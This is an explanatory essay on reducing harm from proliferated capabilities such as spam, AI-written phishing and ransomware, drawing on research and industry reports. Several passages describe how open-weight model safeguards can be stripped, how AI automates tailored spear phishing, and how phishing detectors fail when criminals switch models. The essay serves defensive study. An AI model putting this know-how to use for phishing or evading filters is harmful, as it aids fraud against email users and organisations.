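# What still reduces harm after a dangerous capability has spread to everyone

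## Where harm can still be reduced once everyone has the tool

A capability has proliferated when so many people can obtain it cheaply that withholding it is no longer a workable policy. Anyone can send spam, rent an attack that knocks a website offline, buy ready-made malware or turn a photograph of a classmate into a fake nude. Downstream measures reduce harm without changing who has the capability. Examples include filtering spam, refusing to process payments for criminal merchants, and delisting an image from search results when the person in it asks. Most of these measures are older than today's AI. They matter to AI policy because developers now publish capable models for anyone to download, and because even guarded models will sometimes do damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises planners to expect some incidents from frontier AI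 even with safeguards in place.

Spam is the clearest example of a tool that nobody can take back. Email accepts messages from strangers by design, so anyone with a connected computer and a list of addresses can send spam without needing permission that an authority could revoke. Malware can't be taken back either once its source code leaks, because everyone who downloads the code has a complete copy, and arresting the original programmer doesn't delete those copies.

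Downloadable image generators spread the same way. They are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run their parameters (the "weights"). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Motivated users can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. A takedown therefore reduces some harm without removing the model from circulation, and roughly the same is true of every measure discussed below.

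### From the tool to the damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the route from a technology to its damage into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. A company develops a model that writes well, and the public gains access to it. A criminal uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm comes when someone falls for a message and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files. The impact comes when a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weak points.

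Interventions on the first two steps modify the capability. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, release it in stages, or keep it on its own servers and cut off customers who break the rules. Bernardi and colleagues call interventions after diffusion "adaptation". These aim to reduce harm given the capabilities that exist and how far they have spread. The distinction comes from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

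The case for adaptation rests largely on restrictions on AI models becoming less effective. In 2020, the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By a later count, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Small teams with access to a model's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply. Restrictions affect legitimate users too, since removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to a medical student as well as to a would-be bioterrorist.

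All of that shows that withholding gets harder, but not that adaptation works. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, offers road deaths as a precedent. They began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, and the piece credits seatbelts, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The analogy is encouraging but loose. The piece also credits crumple zones and airbags, which are changes to the car itself, and nobody can make similar changes to an image generator that is already on a stranger's laptop.

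Advocates of adaptation do not present it as a replacement for control at the source. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, argues that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern the models, though the right balance between resilience and nonproliferation remains in dispute. Preparation also takes time, so for AI much depends on the length of the adaptation buffer, the interval between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability.

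### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Adaptation can act at three places, just before each of the last three steps. Avoidance reduces the number of harmful uses. In the spear-phishing case, the arms manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, or the state could make the attempt look too risky. Defence is meant to make the message fail after it arrives, for instance by training staff, flagging suspicious mail and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a successful break-in. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the company keep some false documents on its servers to partly mislead whoever buys the stolen files.

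The measures that police, platforms and victims actually use fall on the chain as follows.

| Measure | How it works | Main place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Platforms, payment firms or web hosts add cost, delay or difficulty, which deters some offenders | Avoidance |
| Prosecution | The prospect of punishment makes the act less attractive | Avoidance |
| Filtering | Software blocks or sets aside suspect messages and uploads | Defence |
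| Hash-matching | A service computes a short code from an image and compares it with the codes of known abusive images | Defence, or remedy for the person shown |
| Provenance and detection | Signed information about a file's origin, or software that looks for signs of synthesis, helps people avoid being fooled | Defence |
| Removal | A platform or search engine takes down a piece of content | Remedy |

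Friction works best at a chokepoint, which is a resource that offenders need, that few firms supply and that is slow or expensive to replace. Police, courts or companies can also seize criminal domains, servers or accounts. This counts as avoidance too, because it removes what offenders would use for the next attempt.

Bernardi and colleagues explain prosecution's place in the table in a footnote. Courts impose penalties long after the damage, but the prospect of punishment discourages people who have not yet acted. Even a severe sentence will therefore deter very little if nobody believes the threat or hears about the conviction.

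Provenance belongs to both halves of the framework, adaptation and control over diffusion. Bernardi and colleagues list it as a defence for voters who might otherwise believe a forged video, which is a form of adaptation. They also list watermarks and provenance tags among the things a company can secure by keeping a model on its own servers, which is control over diffusion. Voters may therefore depend on the tool's maker to attach the labels they read.

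Where hash-matching falls in the chain depends on whose harm is at issue. For a platform, each attempt to upload a known image of child sexual abuse is a use, and hash-matching blocks it. For the child in the picture, the initial harm was being abused and photographed, and blocking another copy limits the damage that follows. Bernardi and colleagues accept this ambiguity and recommend first choosing one use, harm or impact of interest, then identifying the other steps in relation to it.

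### The arithmetic of partial measures

The three kinds of adaptation correspond to the three factors in a simple identity:

harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts in a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $2,000. That is 500 successes and $1 million in losses. If three measures each halve one of these factors, 5,000 attempts at a 2.5% success rate give 125 successes, and at $1,000 each the losses come to $125,000. Three fairly mediocre measures have together removed seven-eighths of the harm.

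Risk analysts use the same structure with real estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. For example, if 10 attackers each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected loss is about $102 million a year. The paper also breaks down the chance of success, because an attacker must get through every necessary step, such as entering the network, running the malicious code and taking the data. Three steps that each work 40% of the time would give a 6.4% chance overall, and a defender who halves the chance of success at any one step also halves the overall chance.

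They built nine such models to see how AI affects cyberattacks. In seven, current AI raised the expected harm. No single factor drove the increase across the set, since AI helped with both the quantity and the quality of attacks. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which come from expert judgement and from language models used in place of experts.

The damage a harmful post does depends on how many people see it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described the company's formula for this damage as views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view. Removing a post is therefore much more useful after ten views than after a million.

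The identity also explains why a capability's danger is not fixed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accounts for this in its thresholds, under which the same released model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the resilience of the society that receives it.

But reducing one factor can cause another to rise. If a filter halves the success rate in the fraud example and the fraudsters respond by sending 20,000 messages, they are back to 500 successes and $1 million. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, made this objection to the formula that US agencies were using to set priorities against terrorism. Intelligent adversaries adapt to the defence, so a planner should predict their best response before choosing a measure.

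Whether offenders will double their efforts depends a good deal on what each attempt costs them. Suppose the fraudster keeps all of the victim's $2,000. At a 5% success rate, an average attempt brings in $100, and at 2.5% it brings in $50. A fraudster who spends a cent per message still profits and may well send more. One who spends $60 worth of labour on each target now loses money and has a reason to stop. The same filter therefore does much more against laborious crimes than against automated ones, and technology that makes attempts cheaper reduces its effect.

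Cox also pointed out that the formula ignores correlation between the factors. For example, the 500 successes could consist of 450 victims who lose $1,000 each and 50 who lose $11,000 each, which still averages $2,000. A filter that catches 250 of the small frauds and none of the large ones would halve the number of successes but cut losses by only a quarter, from $1 million to $750,000.

### Measuring the harm that did not happen

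A measure's effect is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so an evaluator must estimate it, usually from a similar group that the measure did not reach or from the trend beforehand. SQW's *Maradona, the Magenta Book and the counterfactual*, a consultancy's commentary on the British government's evaluation guidance, stresses that a good outcome after an intervention does not prove that the intervention caused it. Suppose monthly fraud reports fall from 1,000 to 800 after a bank installs a filter, while reports at a comparable bank without one fall from 1,000 to 850 over the same months. The filter's estimated effect is 50 fewer reports a month, the difference between the two declines.

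Displacement, the movement of offenders to another tool, site, method or victim, can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Suppose two online markets each host 100 scams a week, police close one, and 30 of its scams move to the other. The closure has prevented 70 scams a week. An evaluator who watches only the closed market will report 100. One who uses the surviving market as the comparison group will report 130, because that market now hosts 130 scams and the closed one hosts none.

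Evidence from ordinary crime suggests that displacement doesn't cancel out the gains from prevention, though people tend to assume it does. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime rather than the offender's character. Displacement appeared in 26% of their 574 observations, and the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit" in which crime also fell outside the intended target, appeared in 27%. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain.

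A narrow evaluation can easily miss some kinds of displacement. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review from a British centre for research on security threats, describes a few. In one case, vehicle theft and robbery rose after burglary security devices were introduced. After new security measures at the port of Rotterdam, port employees became involved in the cocaine trade, changing who did the smuggling.

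How far any of this applies to the internet is uncertain. A spammer can switch servers without the travel and learning of new streets that a burglar faces when switching towns, so displacement ought to be easier online. But some online offenders depend on a particular payment firm or a reputation on a particular forum, which can be slow to replace.

Effects also decay. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against services that sell website attacks, cites some discouraging examples from other areas. LockBit, an operation that locked victims' files for ransom, resurfaced one week after a coordinated police intervention. A forum devoted to hate and harassment recovered within a few months after several technology firms tried to shut it down in late 2022. An operation can resurface without regaining its full strength, so evaluators need to track the volume of harm as well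 as the date of return. Their conclusions can depend on how long they keep tracking it. If a measure prevents 1,000 attacks in its first week and its effect halves every four weeks, it prevents about 6,000 in a year, but extrapolating from the first week would give 52,000.

Because of these difficulties, companies and police forces often publish what they can count, such as blocked messages, deleted posts and arrests. These figures measure activity rather than harm. In the fraud example, a filter that blocks 95% of attempts stops 9,500 out of 10,000 and lets 500 through. If attempts double, it blocks 19,000 and lets 1,000 through, so the published figure doubles along with the harm. Arrests can likewise rise because police got better or because there was more crime, and there would be none if the threat of arrest deterred everyone.

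Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acknowledges the limits of its own removal count in *Content actioned*. In its example, spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. Meta detects the link and removes all 10 million, and the count jumps because that month's spam was crude. The total doesn't show whether people saw the posts a few times or a few thousand times before Meta removed them.

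Meta's preferred alternative, explained in its *Prevalence*, is the share of all content views that landed on violating material. Staff estimate the rate by labeling a sample of views. A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating material. This comes much closer to measuring harm than a count of deletions does, but it assumes that harm rises in proportion to views, and crediting a particular measure with a fall in prevalence still requires a comparison. Prevalence also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so it would fall if offenders moved from public posts to private messages.

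## Email spam: filters, sender checks and banks

Email spam is one of the few online harms that researchers have traced from the message to the payment. Most of their work concerns spam that advertises goods such as pills, replica watches and pirated software. The spammer usually works on commission for an online store, known as an affiliate program. The store supplies the web pages, takes the payment and arranges shipping, and the spammer gets perhaps 30–50% of each sale.

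*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced one such sale from start to finish. In October 2010 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control, sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a web address registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A computer in China directed browsers to the site, and another in Brazil served its pages. The checkout page ran from Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai in India.

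Spammers make a sale only if the email is sent and delivered, the recipient clicks and pays, and the product ships. Mail filters block delivery. Police and internet companies can take away the machines and web addresses spammers use, and card networks can stop the payment.

### What 350 million messages earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated a botnet called Storm to find out how often spam leads to a sale. Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediate machines to the computers that mailed the spam. The same spam would have gone out without the researchers, but they ran eight of the intermediate machines and changed the links in the orders so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised store. The copy counted a purchase attempt when a visitor pressed "Checkout", then showed an error page without asking for a card number.

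Over 26 days, the pharmacy campaign sent 347.6 million messages through the researchers' machines. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. The copied store received 10,522 visits and 28 purchase attempts, or about one attempt for every 12.4 million messages sent. The orders averaged just under $100 and would have brought in $2,731.88.

Whether sending spam is profitable depends on the filters. Revenue per million messages is the number that reach an inbox, times the share of those recipients who buy, times the value of an order. Suppose 1% of messages pass the filters and one recipient in 10,000 buys. Then 10,000 of the million messages reach inboxes and produce one sale, worth about $100. Kanich and colleagues cite a price of a little under $80 per million for hiring someone to send spam, so the campaign makes about $20. If better filters let through only 0.1%, the same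 million messages bring in $10 on average, and the spammer loses about $70.

Storm's spam brought in about $7.90 per million messages, and the store probably took half, so hired delivery would have been profitable only at a twentieth of its price. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves. Their main expense would then be the wages of two or three good programmers, and an extra million messages would cost them almost nothing.

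An operator like that can respond to better filters by sending more spam, a problem to be expected from Cox's objection to the risk formula when attempts are cheap. But a botnet's capacity is finite. Kanich and colleagues handled only about 1.5% of Storm's network and extrapolated that the whole pharmacy campaign might earn $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the store's share. If filters cut the $1.75 million tenfold and the operators couldn't send more, the remaining $175,000 might not be enough to pay the programmers. These figures rest on 28 sales, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns.

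They also measured the filters directly by adding their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About 68 pharmacy messages per million reached a Gmail inbox, 17 per million reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through 1,310 per million. One campaign is not enough to rank the products, but it shows that protection was uneven. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filtering, so spammers could still reach their users.

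### How filters, authentication and reputation work together

A large mail provider decides what to do with a message in several steps. The order varies, but the process runs roughly like this:

1. The receiving server looks up the numerical internet address of the machine that is trying to deliver the message. It can refuse the connection if that address is on a blocklist of known spam sources.
2. It checks SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a public record in which a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. A domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign.
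3. It checks DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a digital signature on the message. The signing domain publishes the key that lets anyone verify it.
4. It applies DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), which connects these checks to the sender's address that the reader sees. The domain in the "From" line must match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner's DMARC record also tells receivers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.
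5. The provider looks at the domain's history, including how often recipients have reported its mail as spam. Software weighs this along with the message's wording, links and attachments, and chooses between the inbox, the spam folder and rejection. Later complaints go into the domain's history.

SPF, DKIM and DMARC check whether a message comes from the domain it claims, not whether it is spam. A spammer can register a domain such as cheap-pills.example, publish the right records and sign every message so that the advertisements pass the checks.

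Authentication lets email providers assign reputation to the right sender. Suppose criminals forge a bank's address on a million scam emails. Without authentication, a provider that lowers the bank's reputation will start blocking genuine statements, while one that trusts the bank's name will let in the scams. With authentication, the provider can reject the forgeries and judge the bank by its own mail. The criminals then have to send from their own domain, where complaints accumulate against them.

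Spammers can abandon a domain with a bad reputation and buy another. In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues found that many domains sold for under a dollar each in bulk. But a new domain has no good history, and Google tells senders in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* to increase their volume gradually, so switching domains takes time as well as money.

Blocklists apply the same principle to machines instead of domains. In the Storm study, 81% of the bots that reported on their deliveries appeared on one widely used list. Bots that were not on the list when they received their orders but were added later took a median of 1.5 hours to appear. Most mail domains accepted less mail from a bot once it was listed. Spammers had turned to botnets partly because blocklists quickly made any single machine useless.

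Filters that rely on sender reputation can miss spam sent by a criminal who has broken into a real person's account, because the account already has a good reputation and its messages pass every authentication check.

### Google's rules for bulk senders

In February 2024, Google tightened its rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These bulk senders must set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and offer one-click unsubscription from marketing mail. They should also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For someone sending 5,000 messages a day, those limits are five and 15 complaints a day. A domain that qualifies as a bulk sender even once keeps that status permanently. In November 2025, Google stepped up enforcement, including by permanently rejecting mail that breaks the rules.

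Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, explained that the new protections were needed because many legitimate bulk senders had configured their systems badly, which let attackers hide among them. The year before, Gmail had started requiring some form of authentication from all senders, and unauthenticated mail to its users had fallen by 75%.

The bulk-sender rules cut unauthenticated mail further. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a post by Valimail, which sells authentication services, relays figures that Google gave Forbes in 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a drop of 265 billion. According to Kumaran, Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so the drop equals about 18 days of blocked mail.

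These are large effects on authentication, but they are weak evidence about harm. If a retailer starts signing 10 million newsletters, or a spammer 10 million advertisements, the count of unauthenticated messages falls by 10 million without any scam disappearing. Forgeries surely account for some of the drop, but Google's total does not separate them from newly signed mail or show how many people lost money or passwords before and after.

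One figure in Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* comes closer. Users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits security features it launched over the year, including a language model that blocks 20% more spam than before. The comparison has no control group, so the sender rules, the new model and a change in what criminals were sending could all have contributed. Users also report only the scams they recognise, so the figure leaves out the most successful ones.

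Even very good filters let through a lot of unwanted mail. Kumaran says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If it blocks nearly 15 billion of these messages a day, up to 15 million a day still get through.

### Taking away hosts, domains and banks

Defenders have also tried to disrupt spam at points other than the mailbox. In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several of the largest botnets. By most estimates, worldwide spam fell by well over half almost overnight, because hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers stopped receiving instructions. The operators found new hosts, and spam was back to around its old volume by the following spring, about four months later.

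Levchenko and colleagues later asked which resource would be hardest for spammers to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, identified the store behind each site, and bought goods from the stores to see where the money went. Domains and hosting turned out to be easy to replace. One Russian registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains, but about 900 others could have taken over the business. Spammers could pay as little as $30 a month for a server whose owner ignored complaints.

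Payment was far more concentrated. Three banks handled it for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, with each site weighted by how much spam promoted it. These were the merchants' banks, which accept card payments on a seller's behalf. Thousands of banks can do this, but few will knowingly accept the risk of serving an illegal pharmacy. Levchenko and colleagues found no middleman willing to open an account in under five days, and opening one directly with a bank could take weeks. The bank also typically holds back part of a risky merchant's revenue for months in case customers demand refunds, and a merchant whose account closes may lose that money.

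The finding was a prediction about what would happen if banks came under pressure, and within about a year they did. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies, with larger fines for banks that broke them, and owners of drug and software brands began to complain about particular merchant accounts. A brand owner would buy a fake product, see which bank took the money, and ask the card network to act.

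McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, used these complaints as a natural experiment. Over two years, they placed orders with 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software, and 429 purchases succeeded. They also knew which merchant accounts had received complaints and when. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They then looked at the next purchase from the same program.

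| Next purchase after an account went out of use | Accounts without complaints (185) | Accounts with complaints (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |
| No purchase succeeded, software only | 18% | 38% |
| No purchase succeeded, drugs only | 18% | 13% |

Complaints usually drove a program to another bank. Overall, they barely raised the share of programs that could no longer take payment, and among drug sellers that share was lower after complaints. Moving was still expensive, because a program lost sales while it looked for a new bank and often left behind over $1 million in withheld revenue. The purchase that led to the complaint cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars.

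Software was different, and McCoy and colleagues think this was because one large software maker kept complaining. It complained about every program, then about each new account the programs opened, so banks had little reason to accept them as customers. One program told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later that all the programs selling software had closed. A drug spammer complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

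The statistics support this less strongly than the quotations suggest. The 38% for software is six accounts out of 16, and about three would be expected at the no-complaint rate. A Latvian bank that served several software sellers also fell into a banking crisis the month the complaints began, so some sellers would have been looking for a new bank anyway. But the comparison also leaves out part of the effect. Both columns contain only accounts that had already stopped working, so the table does not count the closures themselves as an effect of complaints.

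The data have other limits. The researchers placed all their orders through Visa and placed few between April and August 2011. Some programs that seemed dead may have recovered after the study ended. Sellers may have refused some orders because they had spotted an undercover buyer. McCoy and colleagues also measured merchant accounts rather than spam, so they could not say how many fewer messages people received.

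Sellers had plenty of countermoves, though most of them cost money or customers:

- Fourteen drug programs telephoned buyers to check their orders, and others demanded a scan of an identity card or a prescription. One spammer said that only about 10% of orders now went through.
- Two software programs stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, because only the owner of a brand could complain about it.
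- Drug sellers replaced brand names with generic ones such as sildenafil for Viagra, which American customers might not recognise.
- Sellers disguised their business. About 10% of drug transactions had carried a false label, such as groceries or cosmetics, when the study began. By its last two months the figure was close to 70%.
- Some turned to bank transfers, cash on delivery or Bitcoin. Among software sellers, by all accounts, this failed.

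Payment pressure works here because the buyer wants to pay by card and the seller needs a bank to process the payment. Campaigners have since tried it on sites that sell abusive images, and refusing to pay ransoms also targets criminals' income. Payment pressure does nothing about phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, because a phisher who wants a password has no merchant account that a bank could close.

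### Phishing written by AI

Phishing is also where AI has changed the economics most. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial with 101 volunteers. An automated tool searched for public information about each person, then wrote and sent a tailored email, and 54% of its recipients clicked on the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, compared with 56% for AI emails with some human help and 12% for ordinary scam emails from online databases.

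The gap between 12% and 54% mostly reflects tailoring, since human experts did just as well as the AI. The AI's advantage was its lower cost. Tailoring an email used to take a skilled person's time, so it was worthwhile only for valuable targets. The trial's economic analysis found that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The criminal in the earlier fraud example, who spent $60 worth of labour on each target, now spends very little, so a filter that halves the success rate no longer makes the fraud unprofitable.

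Criminals have adopted the tools widely. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry analysis in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. That figure is a fairly loose measure of authorship, because a criminal who uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of an old scam might count the same as one who automates the whole attack. The review also cites $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. This is probably a large undercount, because victims rarely know whether AI wrote the message.

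Filters that depend on wording look vulnerable. Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, without retraining them, and scored each on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. SecureNet, one of the academic detectors, scored 0.64 on a test set whose phishing came from a Llama model, but 0.19 on one made the same way with Claude. A detector can do well in one test and still fail when criminals switch to another model.

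Mail providers can check more than a message's wording. However well a model writes, the message still has to come from some machine and domain, and it usually contains a link that the provider can check. These checks should keep working against mass mailings. The available results are consistent with that, since Google's 35% fall in reported scams came at the end of 2024, well after criminals had access to capable chatbots. But the figure is the company's own and covers only one month, and AI has improved a great deal since.

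Small, tailored campaigns are harder to catch by the sender's reputation. Someone who sends 200 emails a day is far below Google's threshold for a bulk sender, and a 0.3% complaint rate would mean less than one complaint a day. The bulk-sender rules also cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, so they don't protect the workplace accounts that Google hosts. Defenders can use language models too. When researchers in the 2024 trial tested models as detectors, the models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose.

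### Sign-in that a fake page can't capture

If some convincing messages will always arrive and many people will click on them, it makes sense to have defenses that still work after a click. A typical phishing email leads to a copy of a real login page, where the victim types a password. A one-time code sent by text message helps less than it seems to, because the fake page can collect the code too and pass it straight to the real site.

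Phishing-resistant sign-in removes the secret that a victim could hand over. Its most common form is the passkey. When someone creates one, their device generates a pair of cryptographic keys, gives the public key to the website and keeps the private key. At login, the site sends a random challenge and the device signs it with the private key, usually after a fingerprint or PIN check. The browser allows this only on the domain for which the user created the passkey. It finds no matching passkey on a lookalike domain, so the protection doesn't depend on the user recognizing a convincing fake page or a well-written AI email.

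In October 2023, Google made it easier to use passkeys as the default way to sign in to its accounts. Android Authority's *Google debunks claims of major Gmail security alert* (2025) reports that Google again recommended passkeys in September 2025, while insisting that Gmail's protections remained strong.

An account with a passkey is only as secure as the weakest way into it. If the site still accepts a password or resets access by email, a criminal can phish for the password or the reset link instead. Passkeys also don't stop other kinds of email fraud. An employee who believes a fake invoice will use a passkey to log in to the real bank and send the money.

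## Ready-made malware and ransomware

Email is also a common way in for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key needed to read them. In *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, malicious email and phishing together accounted for half of all incidents. Most gangs now also copy the victim's files and threaten to publish them on a "leak site", and some skip the encryption altogether.

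### How malware became a product

Few attackers write their own software. Most need little skill because they use commodity malware, which other criminals sell, rent out or leak. In a typical ransomware gang, a small core team maintains the software and the leak site, while affiliates break into companies and share the ransom with the core team. When the LockBit gang relaunched in September 2025, it asked new affiliates for a Bitcoin deposit of about $500, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). When Spanish and German police broke up the KillSec gang in 2026, one of the three people arrested was a suspected operator aged 16 (Pogorelec, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026).

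An affiliate can buy access to a network from a broker who has already compromised it. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, cites data from the firm Darkweb IQ showing that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Chainalysis puts the median ransom payment in 2025 at $59,556. A buyer collecting that median would recover the cost of access if one purchase in 41 led to a payment at the 2023 price, or one in 135 at the 2026 price. Powerful access to a large company still costs much more than the average.

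Leaks spread the tools further, because people who download the code can change it and owe the author nothing.

| Kit | What leaked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus (2011) | Source code of a program for stealing bank logins, which had sold for thousands of dollars | Other criminals built and sold successors, including Ice IX and Citadel |
| Mirai (2016) | Source code for hijacking cameras and routers, posted by one of its authors | Within a month, an attack using Mirai cut many people off from Twitter and Netflix. New versions kept appearing after the authors pleaded guilty in 2017 |
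| Conti (2022) | A ransomware gang's chats and source code, after it backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Other groups reused the code, including against Russian organisations |
| LockBit (2022) | The builder, a program that produces customised ransomware | Unrelated gangs were using it within weeks |

A gang with a leaked builder still needs a way into networks, a way to launder money, and victims who believe that paying will bring back their files. For this last reason, large gangs invest in decryption tools that work, according to Check Point Research. A smaller gang, Obscura, used ransomware with a bug that permanently destroys files over 1 gigabyte whether or not the victim pays.

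### Blocking macros and closing known flaws

Macros are small programs inside Office documents that automate tasks. Criminals used to email documents with malicious macros and persuade recipients to run them. Office disabled macros by default, but recipients could turn them on with one click on a button in the warning. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove that button for files from the internet. Check Point Research explain in *The Death of Please Enable Macros and What It Means* that the new notice offers only a link to an article about the danger.

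Criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, according to *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, an analysis by the email security company Proofpoint. Many criminals had therefore stopped using macros before Microsoft finished rolling out the block in July. By early 2023, macros had "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data for the year, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023). IBM also saw a dramatic reduction in 2023.

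But criminals switched to other file types. Over the same months in 2021 and 2022, Proofpoint counted nearly 175% more campaigns that used archives, disk images and shortcut files. Whether this increase cancelled out the drop in macro campaigns depends on the starting numbers, which the percentages don't show. For example, if macro campaigns fell from 300 to 102 while the others rose from 40 to 110, the total fell from 340 to 212. If the others instead rose from 120 to 330, the total rose from 420 to 432. Campaign counts also don't show how many recipients' computers were infected.

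The replacements didn't last as well as macros had. In November 2022, Microsoft fixed part of the problem that had made disk images attractive, and major criminal groups used them much less afterwards. The use of shortcut files had already peaked by September. One group that had relied almost exclusively on macros tried as many as six methods in a single month. Changing the default protected people who had never heard of macros, and it seems to have made criminals do more work, even if it didn't keep them out.

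Automatic updates close known flaws without waiting for the user to act. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017, but many computers didn't have it. In Sophos's surveys, the share of ransomware incidents that began with a software flaw fell by 14 percentage points in a year, to 18%. The drop is encouraging but doesn't prove that patching improved, because the share would also fall if criminals found stolen passwords easier to use.

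Updates can't fix a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and this matters more as AI gets better at finding flaws. Updates also don't necessarily remove an intruder who is already inside. According to Check Point Research, The Gentlemen, a gang that appeared in 2025, started with about 14,700 network security devices that its members had already compromised.

### What came back after police seizures

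Emotet was a botnet that sent out infected attachments and sold access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers, and they later used its update system to remove it from victims' machines. Emotet returned that November, and by March 2022 it was sending enough email to cause a visible spike in Proofpoint's macro data. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* again ranked it first among malware by message volume, with over 25 million messages.

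LockBit was soon back online after police seized its servers in February 2024, but it came back much weaker. Before the seizure, it accounted for 20–30% of all victims on leak sites. After its September 2025 relaunch, it listed 79 victims in the last quarter of that year and 163 in the first quarter of 2026, about 8% of the total. Its count then fell in each of the next two quarters, and it dropped out of the top ten. One possible reason, Pogorelec reports, is that affiliates who had left for other gangs had formed new partnerships and saw no reason to return.

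The seizure looks much less successful against ransomware as a whole. Leak sites listed 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,122 two years later. A gang called RansomHub filled much of the gap that LockBit left, then disappeared. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (2025) put the total at a steady 520 to 540 victims a month despite the takedowns. Check Point attributes this to police mostly going after servers and core teams, while the affiliates move to another gang or start their own.

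LockBit's attacks also shifted between countries. Americans had made up over half of its victims, but in early 2026 they made up only 21%, with more victims in Italy, Brazil and Turkey. Check Point Research suspects that the gang was avoiding countries that pursue ransomware aggressively, though it may also have recruited affiliates from different places.

Ransomware might have grown even faster without the seizures, but LockBit's fall alone is weak evidence of fewer victims overall.

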